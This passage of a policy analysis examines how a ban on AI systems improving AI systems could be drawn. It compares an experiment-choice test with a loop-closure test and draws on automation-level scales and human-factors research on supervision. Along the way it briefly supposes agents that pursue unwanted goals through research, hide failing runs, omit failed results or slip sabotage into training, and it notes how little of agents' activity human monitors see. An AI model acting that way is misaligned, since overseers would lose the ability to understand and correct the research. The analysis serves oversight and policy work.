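# Degree of autonomy and loop closure as tests for prohibited AI research automation

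## The proposed ban and the two places to draw the line

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, but it remained a thought experiment for decades. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that it has become plausible because the leading systems can now program, do mathematics, use tools and work coherently for long periods. He adds that AI companies have started to pursue it, although nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

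Scientists, campaigners and some legislators want governments to forbid AI systems from improving AI systems without human involvement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Because AI is already part of AI research, a ban cannot simply exclude it and needs a test to separate permitted assistance from prohibited automation. The test could be based on who chooses the experiments or on what goes into training the next model.

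### How a company makes a model

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training. AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of producing better models. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) caution in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, that little research exists on what this work consists of. So the sequence below is a simplification, and the actual steps overlap and many repeat.

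1. Someone has an idea. Say a researcher wants a model that finds more faults in computer programs, and guesses that worked explanations of past faults in the training data would help. A model can offer guesses like this by the hundred. Judging which of them deserve a test is harder, and people in the field call that skill research taste.
2. The researcher runs a small experiment. She trains two small models, one with the explanations and one without, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a full-size model. An agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster, can write the code, start both runs and repair them when they crash.
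3. She analyses the result. The difference may be chance, or it may vanish in a larger model. AI can compile the comparison and recommend the next experiment.
4. If the gain looks real, the team changes the data or the code for the next full-size model. AI can write the training code, and it can write the explanations too. It also filters training data at many companies, a job that once needed human judgement.
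5. Then comes the large training run. A computing cluster works for weeks or months, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts its training text better and better, and software saves a copy of the weights, a checkpoint, at intervals. AI can watch for faults and restart a stalled run. The consequential decision here is whether to spend the money and the computing time at all.
6. Further training by feedback follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. The grader may be a person, a program that checks answers, or another model. AI can also build the practice settings in which the attempts take place. One company employee told the workshop that he had generated about a thousand of them with internal AI tools, far more than he could have made himself.
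7. Staff evaluate the model for skill and for dangerous behaviour. AI can write the test questions and mark the answers.
8. The company promotes the weights. Weight promotion means accepting one checkpoint as the base for further training, for internal use or for release. A manager can make that decision after reading the evaluations, or a script can promote whichever checkpoint scores highest.
9. People use the model. As Toner and colleagues report, the company's own researchers often get it before the public does, and they put it to work on its successor, the later model whose training or design it influences.

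The last step leads back to the first, so people call the process a loop. A model can influence its successor by two routes. It can do research, proposing, running and interpreting the experiments that determine how the company builds the successor. It can also supply material, when the text, grades or practice environments it produces are used in the training that sets the successor's weights. Most of the difficulty in drafting a ban arises because people can be involved in one route and absent from the other.

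### The wording of the proposals

The best-known wording dates from March 2024, when AI scientists met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), hosted by the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those attending. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". They extended the rule to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Without this extension, a company could claim to comply because its model never changes its own weights and only works on the next model, which is how nearly all improvement happens.

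The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but does not specify any. Self-improvement appears only as an example in the campaign's published questions and answers, on the page headed *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. The example would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers say that the campaign endorses no specific line and that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions.

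Neither group defines its key terms. Approval could mean that a director signs off on each experiment, each training run, or a whole year's research programme at once, and she might not understand what she signs. Assistance is vaguer still, since it could require people to do part of the research themselves or only to pay for the electricity. The Global Call item leaves assistance out and requires only authorization, and *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the Beijing sentence without "and assistance". Without those words, the sentence no longer requires people to contribute anything beyond their consent.

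The word "improve" could cover even routine optimization. One of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that even compiler optimization, which makes programs run faster, involves some intelligence. An AI system that speeds up training code by five percent has arguably improved its successor, since the same budget now buys more training. The Global Call item includes the qualifier "significantly" but doesn't quantify it.

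Both texts also concern what a system can do. On a literal reading, a company would breach them by owning agents that could run the research cycle unattended, even if it never let them do so. An inspector would then have to test the agents, whereas most people who discuss a ban seem to be thinking of what the laboratory does.

The Beijing signatories called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before any real risk of crossing them arose. Two years later, the vocabulary was still unsettled. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a Future of Life Institute statement of 28 September 2026, Brakel urged countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately. A day earlier, the US congressman Ro Khanna, who wants to ban it, had said that nobody yet has the capability, which he described as "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings" (IANS, *Congressman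 Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*). Brakel and Khanna agree on policy but appear to mean different things by the term. Companies also differ, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Some apply the term to any feedback from AI on model improvement, and others only to AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously.

### Why the two simplest bans fail

Forbidding all AI help in AI research would spare legislators the work of defining which kinds to prohibit, but it would also outlaw ordinary engineering. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several weak improvement loops that already exist, including neural architecture search (a program tries many network designs and keeps the best), automated hyperparameter tuning (a program searches for good training settings, such as how large each adjustment of the weights should be), and AI-assisted chip design. None of these much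 resembles an AI system escaping human control. A total ban would also cover code completion and the use of models to grade answers. Toner and colleagues report that some observers consider the use of AI tools in human-directed research as mundane as the replacement of paper by digital spreadsheets. That comparison is open to doubt for the strongest current agents, but it is reasonable for most of what a total ban would cover.

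The opposite course is to forbid only full automation. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) opposes "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", and only where there are no means to monitor and halt the systems. Under a ban on full automation, a company's agents could carry out all nine steps if one employee had to press a button before each large run and each promotion. Even if she pressed it every time, the company would comply because the process would not be fully automated, and its research would proceed almost exactly as it would without her.

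This employee is realistic. Agents can produce more code and experimental results overnight than a person can read in a week, and someone who hasn't read a proposal has no grounds for refusing it. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Commercial pressure also pushes companies to reduce human review. A professor told Field and colleagues that once agents can execute complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck, the companies will try to remove the humans".

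"Meaningless" is perhaps a little strong, because an employee who reads nothing can still stop the work when an alarm goes off elsewhere, and investigators can start with her afterwards. But she doesn't steer the research or slow it much, so a ban that her presence alone satisfies would change very little.

### The two tests

A workable line has to fall between these extremes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can involve a mix of agents, people, automated evaluators and machines, so anyone discussing its autonomous form must specify "the degree and location of human involvement". Each candidate test specifies a location for that involvement.

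Under the experiment-choice test, a company crosses the line once humans no longer choose the experiments.

Under the loop-closure test, a company crosses the line once AI outputs enter a successor's training without human selection.

Human selection here means a decision by a person who could have kept an output, batch or method out of training. The experiment-choice test applies mainly to steps 1 to 3 of the sequence above, where the company decides what to try. The loop-closure test applies from step 4 onward, where the results of AI work begin to shape the new weights.

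The two tests can give opposite results, as two hypothetical laboratories show. At the first, agents choose and run thousands of small experiments a week with no human direction, but staff examine every dataset and code change before it goes into a large run. This laboratory fails the experiment-choice test but passes the loop-closure test. At the second, people choose every experiment, while a model writes practice tasks, grades the attempts and feeds the scores straight into further training without anyone looking at them. This laboratory passes the experiment-choice test but fails the loop-closure test. It is also closer to current practice. Toner and colleagues describe the use of models as judges "at massive scale" for data filtering, safety training and grading, so a strict loop-closure test could rule out much of what laboratories already do.

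How strict either test is depends on what counts as a single decision. If a person who selects a grading model counts as having selected everything the grader approves, almost any company passes the loop-closure test. If a person who sets a research goal counts as having chosen every experiment an agent runs in pursuit of it, the experiment-choice test is just as easy to pass. A drafter can define the unit of decision precisely, but one person interviewed by Field and colleagues said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. Whether a precise version of either test still works depends on which danger the ban is meant to address.

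### Speed and control

Toner and colleagues describe two ways in which automating AI R&D could raise the risks of AI. The first, referred to here as the speed harm, is that progress may become so fast that people have too little time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. The second, the control harm, is that people may lose the ability to understand and control the research itself, and with it the resulting models. Several workshop participants said that the worst form of the control harm would involve AI systems that have acquired unwanted goals and use the research process to advance them. Toner and colleagues present this possibility as more speculative.

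Advocates of limits do not all worry about the same harm. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the signatories argue from speed: AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and AI that improves itself would widen the gap. Employees of the leading companies, in a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in July, likewise complained that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Khanna's stated fear is the loss of human control. Anthropic had both in view in June 2026, when it favoured an option to slow development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up, as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected*. (Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

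The harms can reinforce each other, since people who have less time to check a system understand it less well, but they can also occur separately. If people choose every experiment and agents carry each one out in a tenth of the time, research may move too fast for regulators to keep up, even though people still direct it. Agents might also run a research programme at today's pace, with nobody at the company able to explain why the new model differs from the old one.

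The experiment-choice test could reduce both harms, because human choice takes time and keeps the direction of research with people. How much time is uncertain, since a researcher can approve a hundred experiments in a morning from a list that an AI system has already ranked. The test also doesn't protect against a flaw passed on through training material, as could happen at the second laboratory. The loop-closure test covers that route. It does more about the control harm than about speed, because a person who inspects what goes into training has a chance to catch an error or sabotage before it becomes part of the successor. Agents may still run as many experiments as the computing budget allows, and only the final selection has to wait for a human.

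A company could pass both tests and still move faster than any government can follow. A legislator concerned only with speed might therefore prefer to cap the computing power available for capabilities research, or to make companies wait before using a new model in their own AI R&D. Bodkin and colleagues note that Lifland and others have proposed both measures.

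## Degrees of AI involvement in research, from code completion to whole projects

Whether a company passes either test depends on which decisions its staff still make, and that varies a lot with how they use AI. One ordinary job, improving the filter that selects training text, shows the differences most clearly.

Companies collect far more text from the web than they want to train on, so they filter it. The filter is often a small model that scores each document, and only documents above a cutoff are kept. Suppose a researcher suspects that the current filter discards useful material, such as long forum threads in which programmers work out a problem together. She changes the filter and compares two small models, one trained on the text it now keeps and one on the old selection. The ZGCM Team likewise tested mixtures of training text on a model with 0.3 billion weights when developing a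 Chinese model with about 7.4 billion (*ZGCM-1*, 2026).

### Four degrees of involvement

Code completion is the lowest degree of AI involvement. A program suggests the rest of a line as the researcher types, and she accepts or ignores each suggestion. She writes code faster, but nothing else about the job changes.

In chat-assisted coding, she describes the filter to a chatbot in ordinary words, copies the code it produces into her editor and fixes what doesn't work. The chatbot can also suggest an experiment or explain a puzzling result, but only when she asks, and she runs all the code and experiments herself. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own development work, dates this stage to 2023–2025.

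Agentic coding removes that last restriction. The researcher can tell an agent with access to the code and the computing cluster to add a score for forum threads, test it at three cutoffs and report back. She may never look at the code. She still chooses the comparison and judges the result, although she may be reading the agent's summary rather than the raw scores. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merged into its shared codebase stayed flat for four years, then began to climb in 2025, when its model Claude started to run code as well as suggest it.

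At the fourth degree, agents run the research from question to result. The researcher now asks them to find the filter that makes a small model best at programming, given a fixed amount of training. The agents propose dozens of filters, test them, drop the poor ones and use the results to choose the next round. She may not learn of a particular experiment until the final report, if at all.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. But people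 had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Problems with a clear score suit agents unusually well because the agents can use the score to check their own progress. The filter job also has a clear score, but a filter that helps a small model may not help a large one, and finding that out takes much more compute.

| Degree | Who writes the code | Who picks the next experiment | Who reads the result | Who decides to use the filter |
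|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | The researcher, while AI finishes some lines | The researcher | The researcher | The researcher and her team |
| Chat-assisted coding | The chatbot drafts pieces and the researcher assembles them | The researcher, sometimes on the chatbot's suggestion | The researcher, sometimes with the chatbot's explanation | The researcher and her team |
| Agentic coding | The agent | The researcher | The agent, then the researcher | The researcher and her team |
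| Whole projects | The agents | The agents, within the question she set | The agents, and the researcher at the end | The team, or a script that adopts the best-scoring filter |

The experiment-choice test concerns who picks the next experiment, which changes between agentic coding and whole projects. The loop-closure test concerns who decides to use the filter, which depends more on the company's rules than on its tools. Even a team whose researchers write all their own code could let a script adopt any filter that raises the score.

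### Epoch AI's tasks and levels

The four degrees suit a single job, but a company does many kinds of work at once and may use AI differently in each. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, proposed a finer scheme in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by their tasks, and economists use it to estimate which work AI might take over. Its entry for computer research scientists is too broad to separate these kinds of work, since one listed task, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

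Epoch AI's staff instead compiled more than sixty tasks from the research literature and their own brainstorming and sorted them into six categories. The descriptions below follow OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration*, in which the company applied the taxonomy to its own use of agents. The examples in brackets come from the filter job.

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources (whether the filter is worth a month of someone's time).
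- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications (a new way to score forum threads).
- Build: code and datasets (the scoring program and the text it keeps).
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users (training the two small models).
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and outside work (whether the difference between the two is real).
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions (the memo that recommends the new filter).

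Epoch AI divided the categories further. "Run", for instance, includes monitoring runs, operating hardware and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It also tried to be more precise about tasks that need research taste, because people disagree about how well AI does them.

Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Human-factors researchers have used scales of this kind for decades. In the table, AL stands for automation level, and quoted words are Epoch AI's.

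| Level | Definition | Writing and testing a new filter |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher works alone |
| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | She asks a chatbot what other filters exist |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI completes her code and she checks every line |
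| AL3, collaborates | AI does "large chunks under close human direction", and a person still "makes calls and stitches things together" | An agent builds and runs the comparison she specified |
| AL4, leads | AI completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", and a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" | She asks for a better filter and approves the one the agents bring her |
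| AL5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The filter changes and she learns of it afterwards |

For the experiment-choice test, the boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most. At AL3, a person makes the decisions along the way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) observes that at AL4, people plausibly no longer have to make the granular decisions. They still approve the results, so work at AL4 can pass the loop-closure test if the person approving could really have kept the filter out of training.

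However, each level applies to only one task, and a high level on one task doesn't show how automated the others are. Agents may write the filter's code at AL4 while the researcher picks every experiment. Epoch AI's taxonomy lists choosing the next experiment, committing large amounts of computing to a project, and deciding what goes into the main model as separate tasks. An inspector applying either test would need the levels of those few tasks, while the levels of the other fifty or so would mostly serve as context. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that the list lacks safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

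Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and invites others to find better methods. It also concedes that a list of tasks drawn from human work may fit AI badly. For example, agents that communicate results in some other way may never need to write a summary memo. That task would disappear without reaching AL5, and a share calculated over the old list would understate how much had changed.

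### Where practice stands

The only company-wide figures on this scale come from Anthropic's *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, published in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and estimated the level at which Claude worked. Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

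The share of work Claude collaborates on includes the share it leads, though press accounts can make the two look separate. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that Claude leads 26% and "also collaborates" on about 90%. Roughly two thirds of the work is therefore at AL3, where people still make the decisions, and less than a tenth is below it.

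"Leads" also doesn't necessarily mean setting the direction of research, because an AL4 task may only involve tracking down a bug. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, take the rise to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment, but the share alone can't support that inference. Elsewhere in the same report, they describe decision-making as the least advanced part of the process and say that people still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential decisions to proceed or stop.

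Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By November the share had passed 90%, according to a company statement quoted by Pistillo and colleagues. Engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that the multiple almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

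The share of code written by AI is close to useless as a test for a ban. At the stage of agentic coding, AI can write every line of a laboratory's code while people choose every experiment and inspect everything that goes into training. A share already above 90% also can't rise much further, however much other work the laboratory hands over to AI.

OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, where an agent workday is eight hours of work by one agent. This equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, with many agents running at the same time. Because the measure counts running time, an agent that retries a broken job all night adds as much to the total as one that spends the same hours solving it.

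The figure had risen to 5.7 by the time OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November 2026. Sources differ on the unit. Pistillo and colleagues give 5.7 agent workdays per workday of human labour in one place and per researcher per day in another. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives it per researcher per calendar day. If agents also run at weekends and researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday, and the increase since August would be about 160% rather than 84%.

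OpenAI also sorted its agents' output tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, by Epoch AI's categories. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August agents were producing much more in every category, especially technical help and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. That small fraction is only weak evidence that people still choose the experiments, because choosing takes few words. A recommendation to lower the filter's cutoff fits in one sentence, while the code to test it may run to thousands of tokens. More usefully, OpenAI states directly that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

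AI agents' success rate on delegated research tasks is rising quickly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate, a caveat Infobae attributes to OpenAI.

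Success rates vary widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but in only 35% of those to launch them and 25% of those to write code for serving models. Building the environments where models are trained and evaluated bears directly on the loop-closure test, and the Russian site ixbt reports a 29% success rate for this work in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

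These figures are success rates, which can't be converted into automation levels. An agent might fail at a task that a researcher handed over entirely, or succeed at one that the researcher closely directed. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI uses Epoch AI's task list without reporting levels, so the published figures don't show which of the two companies has automated more.

The evidence about where ideas originate comes from interviews. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers, who work on the initial large training run, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited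 people with all the ideas they named. Researchers have an interest in remembering ideas as their own, though the pre-training staff gave Codex some credit. In the terms of the filter job, some of these researchers seem to have agents running their experiments, while their search for ideas remains closer to chat-assisted work.

The ZGCM project shows a similar unevenness at a much smaller scale. Its researchers directed groups of agents that managed the computing cluster, prepared data and ran quick diagnostic evaluations. The ZGCM Team reports that nine core contributors rated experimentation, monitoring and deployment as more autonomous than the design of the model's architecture or its learning algorithm. Nine people judging their own project is weak evidence, and "experimentation" can cover both carrying out experiments and choosing them, while only choosing them matters for the experiment-choice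 test.

Human safety reviewers see very little of what agents do. Mint reports that in August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week and passed about 50 to people. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that human reviewers see about 0.0001% of transcripts or less. But these reviewers look for misbehaviour and aren't the researchers who asked for the work, so the percentage doesn't measure how often researchers read what their own agents found. That frequency matters more for both tests, but neither company has published it.

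### What one average can hide

Anthropic's 26% is a company-wide figure. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may remain marginally involved in most work on average while AI already leads every task in a particular line of research.

A hypothetical company has ten lines of research, including the filter. Each line consists of the same ten tasks, from choosing the next experiment to writing up the result, which makes 100 tasks of equal weight. AI leads 26 of them, collaborates on 66 and assists with 8. The company can truthfully report that AI leads 26% of its research and works at AL3 or above on 92%, close to Anthropic's figures.

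The 26 AI-led tasks may be spread evenly, two or three to a line, with people making decisions in every line. Or AI could lead all ten tasks in the filter line and all ten in a line that produces practice tasks for training, with the other six scattered over the remaining eight lines. The company would report the same percentages in either case. In the second case, agents would choose the filter experiments, run them, interpret them and propose the next ones, while a person supervised and approved the outcome. The filter and practice-task lines would also both feed directly into the successor's training.

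Separate figures for each kind of task wouldn't distinguish the concentrated case from an even spread. In the concentrated case, AI leads each kind of task in two or three of the ten lines, and an even spread can produce the same counts. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report levels by task category and also to flag any line in which AI leads every task, and in this example only the flag would show the difference.

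A high average can mislead in the opposite direction. If a person chose each next experiment and AI led the other nine tasks in every line, the company would report 90%, yet no line would be AI-led from end to end. That company would pass the experiment-choice test, while the company reporting 26% would arguably fail it in two lines, depending on whether approving an agent's choice counts as choosing.

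In February, AI led at most one task in a hundred at Anthropic. At that share, no line in the example could have been wholly AI-led. At 26 in a hundred, there could be two such lines, or none. An inspector would need records for each line to find out, and the company would have some freedom to decide what counts as a line. If it counts the filter and all its other data work as one line, a weekly planning meeting where people set the priorities is enough to keep the flag off, but the flag goes up if it counts the filter alone, because the meeting then falls outside the line.

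## Levels of automation in human-factors research

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. Its researchers devised their scales of automation with pilots, plant operators and drivers in mind. But their work is relevant to a ban on AI research automation because it includes experiments on people whose job has been reduced to supervision, and a long dispute about whether levels of automation are useful as rules.

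### The ten-level scale

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a scale of ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. The table paraphrases the later, shortened version of the scale and applies it to the researcher with the text filter, who must pick the next cutoff to test.

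| Level | What the computer does | Choosing the next cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | She thinks of it herself |
| 2 | Lists all the options | A program lists every cutoff she could test |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shortlists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It starts the run once she agrees |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | It starts the run in an hour unless she objects |
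| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It starts the run and sends her a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | She can look the run up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It reports the runs it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | She has no say and gets no report |

If the operator does not respond, the work stops at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. A law that requires human approval should specify which of these it means, since a company could describe either as approval. At levels 7 to 9 the computer makes the choice, and the levels differ only in what the operator learns afterwards, which affects an inspector's records.

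The scale describes a single decision, though people often applied it to whole systems. Sheridan said in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

### Four functions instead of one number

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level of automation. In a hospital, a machine can flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the pump that delivers the drug. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the treatment to a doctor.

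A research agent can be rated in the same way. In the table, 0 means people perform the function, 1 means they share it with the agent, and 2 means the agent performs it alone. Two hypothetical companies use the same agent to improve their filters. At company B, security rules keep agents off the computing cluster, so an engineer starts each run the agent requests.

| Function | In the filter job | Company A | Company B |
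|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting scores, logs and published results | 2 | 2 |
| Analysing | Judging whether one filter really beats another | 2 | 2 |
| Deciding | Choosing which filter to test next | 0 | 2 |
| Acting | Starting the runs and repairing them | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 6 |

The totals are equal, but a person chooses every experiment at company A, whereas people at company B start every run without choosing any of the experiments. The experiment-choice test detects this difference, which a single automation score can't show. Adding the scores also assumes that a point for deciding equals a point for acting, but nobody has established a common unit for the two.

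Company A might still let a script decide whether the new filter goes into the next full-size model, and that decision would need its own ratings.

The rows for acquiring and analysing information also matter for a ban, though less. At company A, the researcher bases her choice on evidence that the agent collected and interpreted. If the agent leaves out a failed run, she may choose badly without knowing it.

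### Who takes over when the system fails

The best-known driving scale, J3016, comes from the engineering body SAE International and is largely about who must respond when the automation can't handle a situation. At levels 0 to 2, a person drives or supervises constantly, even if the car steers and brakes. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the person may look away, but she must take over when the system alerts her. At level 4, she doesn't need to take over in those conditions, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop. Level 5 removes the restriction on conditions.

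Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, cite J3016 as evidence that levels can be a basis for regulation in a safety-critical field. J3016 suits that purpose because each level gives somebody a duty, but that person must also be able to perform it. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of the experimental literature, found that drivers who turn to other tasks become less aware of their surroundings. A level 3 driver who has been reading may therefore have to take over with reduced awareness of the road.

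A training run has no exact counterpart to this driver, because nobody can take over and adjust billions of weights by hand. People or software can only stop the run, go back to an earlier checkpoint and find out what went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) recommends automatic shutdown for industrial processes that can be stopped simply and cheaply, and contrasts them with those that someone has to stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight. A training run is closer to the first kind, since stopping it wastes computing time but endangers nobody. If the run crashes or its error suddenly jumps, software can halt it as well as a person can.

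Slow faults are harder to deal with. A grading model may reward wrong answers that look right, so that scores keep rising while the model being trained gets worse. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it, so that the trend isn't apparent until it is beyond control. An agent that restarts a stalled run with slightly gentler settings each time could hide a failure in the same way.

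For these faults, the equivalent of taking the wheel is noticing the problem, diagnosing it and continuing the research without the agents. A laboratory version of the driving levels could distinguish projects that a person watches throughout, projects where she responds when agents report trouble, and projects that agents halt themselves. If the agents are the source of the trouble, only a person who is watching independently offers much protection. She usually has days to respond, whereas a driver has seconds, but she needs to understand the research well enough to take it over.

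### People who supervise automation

In a short paper that argues from earlier studies, Bainbridge explains why that understanding tends to fade. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, so people who only watch lose the skill or never acquire it. She suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, whom nobody would be able to replace. The same could happen in AI research if today's supervisors learned to judge experiments by running their own but their successors never run any.

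Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens. Requiring an operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

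A company usually automates a decision because the computer makes it better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check the computer. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The checker can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. If she has to follow the details, the computer must use methods and a speed that she can follow, even when others would be more efficient. An AI laboratory that wanted meaningful supervision of its research agents would therefore have to give up some of the speed it gained from them.

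Supervisors also tend to make certain mistakes when they are busy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on two of them. Complacency means checking an automated system less than it needs. It appears when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. People then miss problems that the machine failed to flag, or follow its advice when it is wrong.

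Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented bias, which also affected teams. So a company can't assume that senior staff or a second reviewer will solve the problem. A researcher who supervises a dozen agents while writing a paper works under the conditions that produce complacency.

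A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments to measure the effects of increasing automation. The experiments came from fields such as aviation and process control, and each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated how closely that ranking correlated with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means the result rises with every increase in automation, and −1 means it falls with every increase.

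| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people resume the task after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance in routine operation but made people worse at recovering from failures. The effect on workload fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The analysts found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, which casts doubt on the common advice to choose an intermediate level.

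Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects the action. In these, the correlation between degree of automation and ordinary performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The analysts concluded that people who choose actions themselves stay better prepared to take over.

That is close to the boundary the experiment-choice test draws, and it is the best experimental support for that boundary, but the evidence is limited. The analysts made this comparison after seeing the data, and the individual results suggest that the −0.90 came from only two experiments. In 14 of the 18 studies, the participants were students learning a simulated task, whereas a research programme lasts for months. The finding also concerns only the control harm. These experiments do not show that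 human choice would slow AI research enough for institutions to keep up.

### The case against levels as rules

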